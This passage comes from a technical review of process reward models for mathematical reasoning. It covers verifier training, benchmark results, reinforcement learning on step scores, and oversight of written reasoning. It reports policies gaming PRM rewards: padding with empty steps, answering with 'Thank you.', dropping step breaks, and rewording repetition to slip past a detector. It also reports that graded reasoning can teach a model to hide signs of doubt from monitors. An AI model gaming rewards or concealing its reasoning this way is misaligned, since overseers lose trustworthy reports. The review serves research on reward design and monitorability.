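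A pairwise loss that depends only on the difference between two scores would be the same for 0.95 and 0.90 as for 0.15 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, a PRM would accept both steps in the first pair and reject both in the second. Pairwise training therefore suits guided search, which only has to rank candidates, but it does not directly teach the PRM when to reject a step.

PRM800K yields about 26,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect next step after the same prefix. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues take a later step from a solution and use it as the incorrect next step after an earlier prefix. After "4 × 12 = 48", for example, the correct next step would be "48 − 18 = 30" and the incorrect one could be "30 ÷ 3 = 10". This increases the number of pairs to about 220,000 without new human labels.

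However, a step that comes early can still be valid. A reader who knows that the teacher keeps 18 of 48 markers can fill in the missing subtraction, so "30 ÷ 3 = 10" is true and follows from the problem and the first step. Some steps can also come in either order. For example, a solution that finds the total cost of pencils and pens can calculate the cost of the pens first. Training on these pairs may teach a PRM to reject shortcuts and unusual orders along with real errors.

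The training then moves from easy pairs, where the scores differ by more than 0.5, to hard ones, where they differ by 0.1 to 0.2. Agrawal and colleagues discard every pair in which the PRM scores the invalid step higher because they consider these too difficult to learn from reliably, but these are also the pairs in which a false positive would mislead a search.

The table shows how each change affected the Qwen PRM on PRMBench. "Gradual" means that training proceeded from easy to hard pairs.

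| Training | Invalid steps accepted, % | Valid steps rejected, % | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.34 | 4.27 | 65.5 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.13 | 7.10 | 67.0 |
| The same, gradual | 60.58 | 7.20 | 67.3 |
| Ordinary loss, 132,000 pairs with later steps | 67.00 | 6.00 | 65.6 |
| PRISM: pairwise loss, 132,000 pairs, gradual | 47.13 | 12.69 | 68.0 |

The later steps helped much more with the pairwise loss than with the ordinary one. Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM gave the Qwen PRM a better trade-off between missing faulty steps and rejecting valid ones across different thresholds, so it did more than make the model stricter. But because valid steps are far more common on PRMBench, PRISM rejects nearly 6,000 more of them while catching about 2,900 more faulty ones.

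The results by category support the objection to using later steps. The score for circular logic rose 11.0 points to 66.0, while the scores for missing conditions and redundancy rose 4.7 and 4.4 points. The score for factual errors rose only 2.1 points, and the score for overconfident falsehoods fell 2.9. PRISM evidently improved the PRM's detection of out-of-place steps more than its detection of false ones.

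On ProcessBench, where people marked naturally occurring errors, the retrained PRM did no better overall. By the last training round that Agrawal and colleagues report, it found the first error in 58.5% of the flawed OlympiadBench solutions, up from 54.6%, but it accepted only 72.6% of the error-free ones, down from 85.5%. Average F1 across ProcessBench's four parts fell by about 0.7 points, although the paper's abstract claims an improvement on both benchmarks.

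Agrawal and colleagues nevertheless report better results when the PRM chooses solutions, with gains of up to 33% in best-of-N and 22% in guided search. Unlike the method in their theorem, their best-of-N totals the scores for each final answer, so a single overrated solution rarely decides the outcome. The MATH tests used 100 problems, so an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 5 points. The large gains are hard to attribute to chance, but the theorem does not explain them.

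### Writing out a check before judging

Most PRMs discussed so far in this section produce a score in one pass and have no room to work through a calculation. A generative PRM writes its verdict as text. In the two-stage form that *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes, it first writes a critique and then uses it to judge the step. *ScalePRM* (2025) distinguishes generative PRMs that write only a verdict for each step from those that give a rationale first.

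ProcessBench offers some evidence that written reasoning helps. In tests by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 when prompted to find the first error, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o. The best Qwen PRM scored 78.3. o1-mini's advantage over the PRM nearly disappeared on PRMBench, where o1-mini scored 68.8 on a subset of the cases and the same PRM scored 68.2 on the full set.

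Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, found that reasoning models are unreliable judges without further training. Changing a few words in the instructions could shift the F1 score by three to four points. Some models began solving the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, or repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

ThinkPRM is a verifier trained on 1,000 checks that QwQ-32B-Preview wrote of PRM800K solutions. Checks were kept only if they had the right format, were not too long and reached the same verdict as the human annotators on every step. The 1,000 checks contain about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of the number in PRM800K. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench than an ordinary PRM trained from the same base model on the full dataset, and it also did better on science and programming questions.

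This comparison controls for the base model but not for the amount of computation. A ThinkPRM check typically takes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, while an ordinary PRM scores the whole solution in one pass. In guided search, the check is repeated at every step for every candidate. A fair test would give the ordinary PRM the same amount of computation, for example by using it to select from more solutions.

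In Agrawal and colleagues' table, the 7-billion-parameter ThinkPRM rejects 50.89% of invalid steps, compared with 30.66% for the Qwen PRM, but it also rejects more valid ones. GenPRM rejects steps much more readily still. Writing out a check therefore does not determine whether a PRM will tend to accept invalid steps or reject valid ones.

A correct verdict also doesn't show that the written reasons are sound. Khalifa and colleagues filtered their training checks by verdict only and acknowledge that some may contain spurious reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for mathematical proofs with a verifier that lists the issues it finds and then scores the whole proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier has to examine the steps to find the issues, but it is not a PRM because it does not score each step.

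At first, the verifier earned reward only for using the right format and matching the score from human experts. It could therefore earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing an issue. To prevent this, a second model, the meta-verifier, was trained to check whether the reported issues exist and justify the score. Multiplying the reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier also produced those quality ratings, so part of the increase may reflect its own biases.

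For the hardest problems, the system checks each proof 64 times and stops early if a proof passes every check. If a verifier misses a given error half the time and each check is independent, 64 checks will almost certainly find it. But the checks all come from the same model. If 1% of wrong proofs contain an error the model can never detect, its false-positive rate cannot fall below 1%, however many checks it runs. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. With a 1% chance of a false alarm per check, a correct proof would pass all 64 only 53% of the time.

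Human experts then graded the best proofs and judged that the system had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. This is good evidence that repeated checking can work for difficult proofs, though there were only 18 problems and the same model wrote and checked the proofs.

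A more recent generative PRM, *GPRM* (2026), uses the rest of the solution to judge each step. It checks whether the step is logically and computationally correct, whether it helps solve the problem, and whether later steps make reasonable use of it. Only the first check tests validity. A valid step could fail the third because the policy did not use it or misused it afterwards, so the judgment depends partly on the policy, as rollout labels do. Guided search also takes more compute, because the policy has to complete the solution from every candidate step before *GPRM* can score that step.

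## What happens when a model is trained to raise its step scores

Reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes, while best-of-N and guided search only choose among texts it would already write. If a PRM overrates some kind of text, the error affects selection only when the policy produces that text. Training makes the text more common, and each round starts from the policy that the last round produced.

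### How much a scoring error is worth

Developers usually keep the trained policy close to the original one by penalising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a single step $s$, Agrawal and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}[r(s)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the PRM's score, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the original policy, $\pi$ the trained one and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy has a known form:

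$$\pi^*(s) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\, e^{r(s)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The constant $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training that reached this optimum would multiply the odds of one step against another by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the first step's score minus the second's.

Suppose the policy words the first step of the markers solution plainly 99% of the time and pompously 1% of the time. Both versions are valid, but the PRM scores the pompous one 0.5 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the pompous version by $e^5$, or about 148, raising them from 1:99 to 148:99. The policy now uses it 60% of the time. Best-of-16 would choose it at most 15% of the time, because only 15% of sets of 16 solutions contain it.

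Overrating an invalid step does less harm if the valid alternative still scores higher. Suppose the policy writes 48 − 18 = 36 in 10% of its solutions and 48 − 18 = 30 in the rest, and the PRM scores the correct step 0.9. If the PRM gives the wrong step 0.6 when it should give 0.1, that step is again about 148 times as likely after training as it should be, but its share still falls from 10% to about 0.55%. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a PRM mainly needs to rank steps correctly, which is the aim of their PRISM training.

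However, the policy can write text that contains no mathematics, as well as correct and incorrect versions of a step. If the PRM scores such text higher than a correct calculation, training favours it.

### A policy trained only on PRM scores

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. PRM scores were the only reward. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several solutions to each problem and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

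With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy on the same problems peaked at 3 to 4%. This PRM estimates the chance of success, so an average above 0.8 was far too high. Tiwari and colleagues describe the resulting solutions as elaborate but flawed.

With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

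The sentence contains no false statement, so the Qwen PRM did not accept an invalid step. A PRM that measured validity perfectly might also score it 1.0, and the solution has no later step to lower the minimum score. The reward was unsuited to its purpose because the policy could get it without solving the problem.

The low accuracy in the Skywork run is harder to interpret. AIME has 30 problems a year, so 3 to 4% is about one problem, and a model this small might have failed with any reward. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025) reports that early reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter model brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. In *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 10.0% after training on other competition problems, even though the reward depended on the true answers.

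Tiwari and colleagues show that PRM reward can rise to a high level without any matching gain in accuracy. They do not report a run that trains the same policy on the same problems with a reward for correct answers, so it is unclear how much accuracy there was to gain, or whether the PRM kept the policy from learning something that a better reward would have taught it.

In a separate test, artificially optimised text could raise the smallest Skywork PRM's scores for flawed solutions above 0.9, but it had little effect on the scores of the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs.

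### How much of the gain was style

To find out what the Skywork PRM had rewarded, Tiwari and colleagues ran the trained policy on the AIME problems from 2025 and reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average scores were:

- 0.246 for the original policy's solutions
- 0.641 for the trained policy's solutions
- 0.472 for the trained policy's solutions after rewording

Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording then lowered it to 0.472, a loss of 0.169, or 43% of the gain. The paper attributes this 43% to style and calls the other 57% the content component.

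The 43% estimate lacks a control because the original policy's solutions were not reworded. Rewording might lower any solution's score, for example by replacing phrases that are common in the PRM's training data. If it lowered the original policy's average by 0.05, the gain between reworded solutions would be 0.472 − 0.196 = 0.276, and style would account for only 30% of the total gain. In PRM-BiasBench, rewording barely lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores, but that test used ordinary solutions to mostly easier problems.

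The content that remains after rewording may not be better reasoning either. A reworded solution keeps its length, its order and its choice of what to mention, and a policy can learn to include impressive but useless calculations. If accuracy on the 2025 problems stayed as low as on the 2024 ones, nearly all of the 0.395 was undeserved, whether or not it remained after rewording. People could check whether the reasoning improved at all by marking the first error in solutions from before and after training.

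### Four ways to credit a step

Many training methods credit each step with its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps, rather than giving the whole solution a single reward. If the rewards are PRM scores between 0 and 1, every extra step adds to the total.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed the effects of training a model to raise its step scores and tested two fixes. Their Clip rule subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so a step can reduce the total reward but never increase it. Their Delta rule subtracts the next step's score from each score and drops the last step's score. When these differences are summed from a given step onward, the later scores cancel, so each step before the last receives only its own score as credit.

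Cheng and colleagues credit each step with the lowest score from that step on, and give no credit to steps after the lowest-scoring one. The table applies all four rules to the markers solution, whose steps score 0.98, 0.10 and 0.20. The last column shows the credit for step 1 if the policy adds ten meaningless steps that score 0.20 each.

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 1 with ten extra steps |
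|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.28 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3.28 |
| Clip, threshold 0.9 | −1.50 | −1.50 | −0.70 | −8.50 |
| Delta | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

Only the sum rewards the extra steps, even though the PRM scores them low. Clip discourages them, but it also penalises valid steps that score slightly below the threshold, so it can push the policy towards shorter solutions. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) discusses Clip and Delta alongside CoLD's length penalty.

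The KL penalty is weak protection against extra steps. The optimal policy multiplies each whole solution's original probability by $e$ to the power of its total reward divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an extra step that scores 0.9 contributes a factor of $e^9$, or about 8,100. The optimal policy therefore favors adding the step unless the original policy would write it less than about once in 8,100 cases.

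### What summed scores did to a policy

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with two rewards, one for a right final answer and one for the PRM's score at each step. In their main settings, a right answer was worth 5 points and each step up to 1 point, so six unnecessary steps scoring 0.9 each were worth more than the right answer.

The policy learned to write many short, empty steps. When it was asked for the tenth term of a sequence, its first five steps, including "Understand pattern." and "Solve.", contained no mathematics but scored between 0.93 and 0.98. The later steps were each a single word or an emoji, and most of those in the printed extract scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The total reward was 146.

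High scores for the first five steps may be accurate estimates of step value. Gao and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels from eight rollouts. The step "Understand pattern." doesn't stop a rollout from reaching the right answer, so it gets a positive label on any problem the policy can solve. Summing such scores counts the same chance of success again at every step.

The table shows accuracy on MATH, in percent, with the policy's most likely solution and with a randomly sampled one.

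| Reward | Most likely solution | Sampled solution |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Right answers only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Right answers + summed PRM scores | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Right answers + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Right answers + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Right answers + Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The result for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell in the later passes. It fell even though the reward was based partly on the true answers throughout training.

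Clip and Delta removed the damage, but the PRM then added little. Training with the PRM and both rules gave accuracy 0.86 points higher than rewarding right answers only. This difference could be chance, since its standard error is about 0.9 points if the two results on the 5,000 test problems are independent. The combination improved all six models on nearly every measure, which is better evidence that it helps. The strongest model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gained only 0.08 points over its original accuracy on MATH when scored on its most likely solution, though it had already gone through reinforcement learning.

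### Training on the weakest step

Cheng and colleagues argue that summing step scores is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. They also point out that developers often rank finished solutions by their lowest step score but train policies on the sum.

Their implementation uses a smooth version of the minimum. It replaces each score $r_i$ by

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

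and then sums as usual. The fraction gives low scores a large weight, much like the pooling formula in Jia and colleagues' weakest-link method. With their setting of $T = 0.1$, the three scores in the markers solution become 0.0001, 0.073 and 0.054. They add up to 0.127, close to the minimum of 0.10.

In one experiment, a PRM trained on PRM800K provided the rewards for training three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. When credit was based on the sum of step scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. One solution shows why. Its first three steps only planned the work and received positive credit, between 0.82 and 2.54, while the six steps that carried out the plan all received negative credit. The trained model learned to describe how it would solve a problem and then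 stop. When credit was based on the minimum step score instead, all nine steps received negative credit, with the largest penalty at the first wrong step.

With the minimum, the same model trained stably for over 200 steps. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on the five benchmarks. In the last column, the policy received PRM scores on all problems and a reward for correct answers on a tenth of them.

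| Model | Before training | Right answers only | PRM only | PRM + 10% right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

A policy trained only on a PRM's step scores did about as well as one trained on ground-truth answers, and Cheng and colleagues report that it reached the same accuracy on MATH500 in about 30% as many training steps.

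The combined reward appears to do best, but almost all of its five-point lead with Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from AMC23, a 40-problem test on which it scored 82.5% against 60.0%. Its average lead on the other four benchmarks is 0.6 points. The leads with the other two models are more convincing because they remain at about 3.5 points without AMC23. For Qwen2.5-7B, an appendix lists the same five benchmark scores for a run with the combined reward as the main results list for the PRM alone, so at least one label is probably wrong.

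The PRM still depended on human supervision, because it had learned from PRM800K's human labels. Developers can save labeling work by reusing those labels to train several policies, including on problems without known answers.

### What the minimum does not prevent

Taking the minimum step score removes the incentive to add steps, but it encourages the policy to write as little as possible, because each additional step is another chance of a low score. In all of Cheng and colleagues' runs with PRM scores alone, the policy eventually exploited this. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM reward rose at training step 270 while accuracy fell sharply, and the policy was answering problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all.

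Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM processes text from left to right, so its score for a step cannot reflect whether anything follows. It therefore scores a polite phrase as the harmless opening of a longer solution. The same explanation fits the Qwen PRM's perfect score for an empty opening sentence. Cheng and colleagues call this kind of hacking inevitable with current non-generative PRMs. Giving no reward to solutions without a final answer would block these particular outputs, but the policy could then add a guess to the polite phrase.

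Their KL penalty was also too weak to restrain the policy much. With $\beta = 0.001$, an undeserved reward of 0.5 would multiply the odds of the output that received it by $e^{500}$ at the optimum. That left early stopping as the main protection. Cheng and colleagues saved the policy every 50 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best results. A developer without true answers could not choose a checkpoint this way, because the PRM reward was still rising when the policy got worse.

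Small details of the reward can also change what a policy learns. Training methods usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem. In another run, Cheng and colleagues used the average reward per step, which penalized solutions with more steps more heavily. The policy learned to leave out the double line breaks that mark the end of a step, so the PRM received the whole solution as a single step.

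Checking final answers against the true ones helps against these failures but does not rule out others. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM scores in a run with the combined reward, accuracy collapsed at training step 365. Four steps earlier, the policy had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, so the answer check accepted them. Cheng and colleagues tried giving no answer reward to solutions with repeated text, but the policy began repeating itself in different words, which their detector missed.

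### Two reports of failure

*DeepSeek-R1* is the best-known case of a developer deciding against PRMs. It lists them under unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

1. It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be too poor, and human labels do not scale.
3. A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the process.

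*DeepSeek-R1* still describes PRMs as good at reranking solutions and guiding a search, but concludes that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were limited compared with the computation they required. It gives no accuracies or details of the PRMs, so readers can't tell whether the training used summed scores or how long hacking took to appear.

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search as AlphaZero does, repeatedly searching for solutions and training both the policy and a value model on the results. A text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, so DeepSeek limited how far each node could expand, which sometimes left the search stuck with mediocre solutions. The value model guides every step of the search, and DeepSeek found it difficult to train one accurate enough for the policy to keep improving. Search with an already trained value model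 did improve answers, which is consistent with Ma and colleagues' gains from guided search.

For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek instead used fixed rules to reward correct answers and formatting. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that also covers later models, the developers avoided neural reward models at this stage to prevent reward hacking. They added learned preference rewards only in a final stage that covered all kinds of tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* cautions that its failed attempts with PRMs and tree search do not show that these methods cannot work.

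In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (November 2025), Liu, Dhole and colleagues reported that they had tried a wide range of process rewards and found none effective. They trained three Qwen models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on artificial puzzles, such as working out the price of a dish from a chain of price comparisons, or answering "Unknown" if a link was missing. The step rewards came from a language-model judge, from rules that checked intermediate values, or from the uncertainty in the policy's predictions. They do not list a trained PRM among these rewards.

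The rules are the most informative of the three because checking an intermediate value against the true one should produce few false positives. If even that reward did not help, inaccurate step scores were probably not the main obstacle. Rewarding only the final answer also failed on the price puzzles, where all three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time. Methods such as GRPO learn from differences between sampled solutions, so they learn nothing when every sample fails in the same way. Liu and colleagues solved this for the largest Qwen3 model by adding a correct solution to every group of samples, which raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 99.3%. Their report is therefore weak evidence about PRMs, but it shows that step rewards cannot replace successful examples when the policy produces almost none.

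### When step rewards have helped

The successful runs shared some conditions. Cheng and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both started with policies that could already solve a fair share of the problems, and prevented extra steps from raising the reward. Their best runs also included some reward for correct answers. Wang and colleagues' earlier gains with *Math-Shepherd* came from models that solved most GSM8K problems before training. Tiwari and colleagues used a policy that solved almost none of its problems, and they did not reward correct answers, so their failure does not contradict these successes.

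Errors in the PRM also affect the policy trained on its scores. Agrawal and colleagues report that PRMs retrained with PRISM led to better policies, although the largest gains they highlight are for guided search and best-of-N.

To separate these influences, researchers could train the same initial policy on MATH problems with different rewards. They would use a PRM from before or after PRISM training, take the sum or the minimum of its step scores, and include or omit true answers for a tenth of the problems, in every combination. A run with true answers for every problem would show how much the policy can learn. They should decide when to stop training in advance, or by using a separate set of problems, so that the test answers do not influence the choice.

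Such a comparison should also examine the reasoning itself, because the original argument for PRMs was that a right answer can come from bad reasoning, and all of these training studies judge the policy mainly by its final answers. Researchers could take policies trained with and without a PRM that reach the same accuracy, and have people look for the first error in solutions with a right answer. If the PRM-trained policy made fewer such errors, step rewards would have an advantage that accuracy does not measure. If it made as many but received higher PRM scores, training would have made the PRM less useful for finding these errors.

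## Using step scores to check a model's reasoning

An overseer can also use a PRM only to check what a model has written, without selecting or training anything. If every step of a solution scores above 0.9, the overseer still has to decide what to conclude about the model's reasoning.

### Validity, usefulness and causal role

An overseer might hope that a high-scoring step has any of three properties, which can occur separately. The markers problem gives an example of each:

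- **Validity.** "The 4 boxes hold more than 40 markers" is true and follows from the problem, although it brings the solution no closer to the answer.
- **Usefulness.** "48 − 18 = 36, which I should check by adding" contains a false statement, but the check usually leads the policy to the right answer.
- **Causal role.** A step has a causal role if writing it helped to produce the answer. A policy that has memorised the problem answers 10 whatever it writes, so even a flawless "48 − 18 = 30" plays no part.

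The annotators of PRM800K saw that a valid step is not always useful. In an early phase of annotation, a solution could continue from a step that was correct but made no progress. Lightman and colleagues report that such solutions often got stuck in endless sequences of reasonable remarks.

Human labels mainly record whether a step is valid, and rollout labels record whether it is useful. Neither shows a step's causal role, meaning whether it made a difference, because annotators see only the text and rollouts start after the step. The policy that has memorised the markers problem succeeds from every prefix, so all its steps get perfect rollout labels. In some datasets, the rollouts even come from a different model than the one that wrote the solution. A PRM could therefore predict all its training labels correctly while its scores give no information about causal role.

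### The alignment argument for process supervision

Lightman and colleagues also recommended process supervision for AI alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. Training on outcomes treats a right answer as a proxy for good reasoning, and a model may learn to exploit the proxy. Rewarding steps that people endorse encourages good reasoning directly and should make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

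Safer methods sometimes make a model perform worse, which researchers call an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues wrote of a "negative alignment tax" because their PRM selected better solutions than their ORM, which could encourage developers to adopt the method. However, they deliberately did not train a policy on the scores, so their result does not show that a policy can learn endorsed reasoning without performing worse. The collapses in the previous section show that performance can drop sharply. Lightman and colleagues also caution that their result may not hold outside mathematics.

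The argument depends on people having judged the steps. Annotators for PRM800K were instructed to mark a step as negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, or contained a calculation that was hard to verify. The labels therefore favoured reasoning that a person could check.

When labels come from rollouts, no person judges the steps. A step that multiplies two six-digit numbers without showing the work gets a positive label as long as the rollouts succeed. Training again uses right answers as a proxy for good reasoning, but spreads the reward over the steps. This may still help locate errors, but it doesn't support the claim that the model learns reasoning people approve of. When a language model labels the steps, that claim holds only to the extent that the labelling model's judgements match people's.

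### Measuring which steps change the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step by its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the chance that the policy reaches a specific answer from the prefix $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is that chance after adding step $a$. In most cases, this is the answer the model originally gave, whether right or wrong.

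In one geometry problem, the model questioned its own work twice in similar words. Raising a possible error in the problem setup did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. But when it questioned the coordinates of point A, it found a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%, giving that remark an advantage of 0.42.

For the main analysis, three small Qwen3 models each wrote 1,800 solutions to 180 problems, and Du and colleagues ran 50 rollouts per step. With 50 rollouts, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for a success rate near 50%, and 10 for the difference between two such rates. To reduce this noise, the team divided each solution into stretches where the success rate stayed roughly constant and looked for jumps between them. They called a step consequential if the jump was at least 95% likely to exceed 10 percentage points.

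Only about 2% of the smallest model's steps were consequential. Nearly all solutions to the hard AIME problems contained at least one consequential step, but many solutions to easier problems contained none.

A step can be necessary even if its advantage is zero. If a policy always solves the markers problem, the step "48 − 18 = 30" has an advantage of zero because the policy would have written it anyway. But the policy might fail if something prevented it from subtracting. Du and colleagues make the same point with a logical expression whose parts the model has to evaluate.

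This weakens their conclusion that the smallest model, in thinking mode, had effectively solved many problems before it began to write. They infer this because switching on thinking mode raised the share of solutions with a high chance of success from the first step onward from 24% to 61%. But each rollout includes the rest of the reasoning, so a high chance at the start shows only that the model reliably solves the problem when it can reason in writing. Asking the model for its answer immediately would show whether it needs the written reasoning.

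A large advantage is better evidence that a step played a causal role, because it means the answer is more likely after that step than after whatever else the policy might have written.

### Whether a reader can find the important steps

Measuring advantage this way takes a lot of computation. A solution with 100 steps needs about 5,000 rollouts, so it would help if a reader could find the consequential steps from the text alone. Du and colleagues prompted four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters to rate each step's advantage. They also trained a critic from each model to predict that advantage.

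They ranked the steps by predicted importance and measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the consequential steps come first. A random ranking scores about 0.02. Because the rollout estimates are noisy, even a perfect reader could not score 1, so they estimated a ceiling by testing how well one half of the rollouts predicted the results of the other.

The best untrained judge scored one ninth of the ceiling on one test set and one sixth on the other. Trained critics did better on solutions with a wrong final answer (0.18 to 0.32, against a ceiling of about 0.6) than on solutions with a right one (0.065 to 0.10, against a ceiling of 0.51 to 0.64). Part of the difference may arise because the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer, which makes it easier to identify.

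The critic with 1.7 billion parameters did about as well as the one with 27 billion on familiar problem sets. Du and colleagues suggest that the text of correct solutions may contain little usable information about which steps matter. A shortage of training data could also explain the result. The training data, four fifths of five problem sets, amounted to about 1,200 solutions per policy and contained few consequential steps. Training on several times as many solutions would help distinguish the two explanations.

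These judges and critics were not PRMs trained on validity, and a PRM that measured validity perfectly would not score consequential steps higher than other valid steps. A step's importance, like its value, also depends on the policy.

In another experiment, Du and colleagues gave a model 100 descriptions of personal conflicts and asked whether the person telling the story was in the wrong. Adding a hint that suggested a verdict raised the share of cases in which the model gave that verdict from 37% to 95%. It also lowered the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. A PRM could approve each sensible argument in a hinted response even though the hint had mostly settled the verdict.

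### Rewarding reasoning for its causal role

Since ordinary step labels do not cover causal role, some researchers have tried to reward it separately. They delete steps or insert errors, and reward the policy if its answer changes or becomes less likely. *CRoS* (2026) keeps the steps but scrambles their order, and calculates

$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\tilde s^{(j)})$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, $s$ is the original reasoning and $\tilde s^{(j)}$ is one of $M$ scrambled versions. If the answer "10" is a single token with a probability of 0.9 after the original reasoning, and 0.6 and 0.5 after two scrambled versions, then $F$ is about 0.50. Among the sampled solutions with a right answer, those with a higher $F$ get a larger reward.

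The experiments used Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, trained on logic and number puzzles. With two rewards based on deleting steps, its reasoning averaged 350 and 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 when only right answers earned a reward. A language-model judge found 41% and 31% of the steps informative, compared with 52% for the answer-only reward. Fewer than a third of the solutions explicitly derived their answer with the deletion rewards, compared with 74% with the scrambling reward.

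This is probably because an answer that is close to a guess changes easily when any part of the reasoning is missing, so the policy could earn more reward by writing less useful reasoning. Inserting errors instead discouraged self-correction, because a policy that corrects an inserted error keeps its answer and loses the reward. The share of solutions with self-correction fell from 18% to 12%.

The scrambling reward gave the best accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles, 46.8% compared with 41.8% for rewarding right answers only, although each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If a solution contains two calculations that work equally well in either order, scrambling them would not reveal that the answer depends on both. A frozen copy of the original model computes the score, so $F$ measures how that model uses the reasoning, not how the trained policy does.

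After this training, the model acknowledged a hint in 34.0% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, up from 20.2% before training. But it also followed hints more often, at a rate of 21.8%, up from 10.6%. If both measurements count the same kind of change, unacknowledged hints changed about 8.5% of all answers before training (0.106 × 0.798) and about 14.4% afterwards (0.218 × 0.660). In that case, an overseer who relied on acknowledgements would miss more hint-changed answers after training, even though the model acknowledged a larger share of them.

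### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Rewarding written reasoning is riskier when people also read it for oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If the reward depends on the reasoning, training reinforces reasoning that the grader scores highly, even if that reasoning does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

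For example, a policy might write 48 − 18 = 36 and then correct it. A PRM that penalises the wrong step could teach the policy to subtract more carefully, or just to leave out its false starts. Either change would raise the score, but the second would also hide from the overseer a sign that the policy had been unsure.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, gives early guidelines for the safety documentation that OpenAI believes should be required before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under these guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring.

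A PRM that rewards the steps of that reasoning is such a grader, so the guideline would exclude it. Developers could still use a PRM to monitor the reasoning without rewarding it. They could also use it for best-of-N, as long as they do not later train the policy on the selected solutions.

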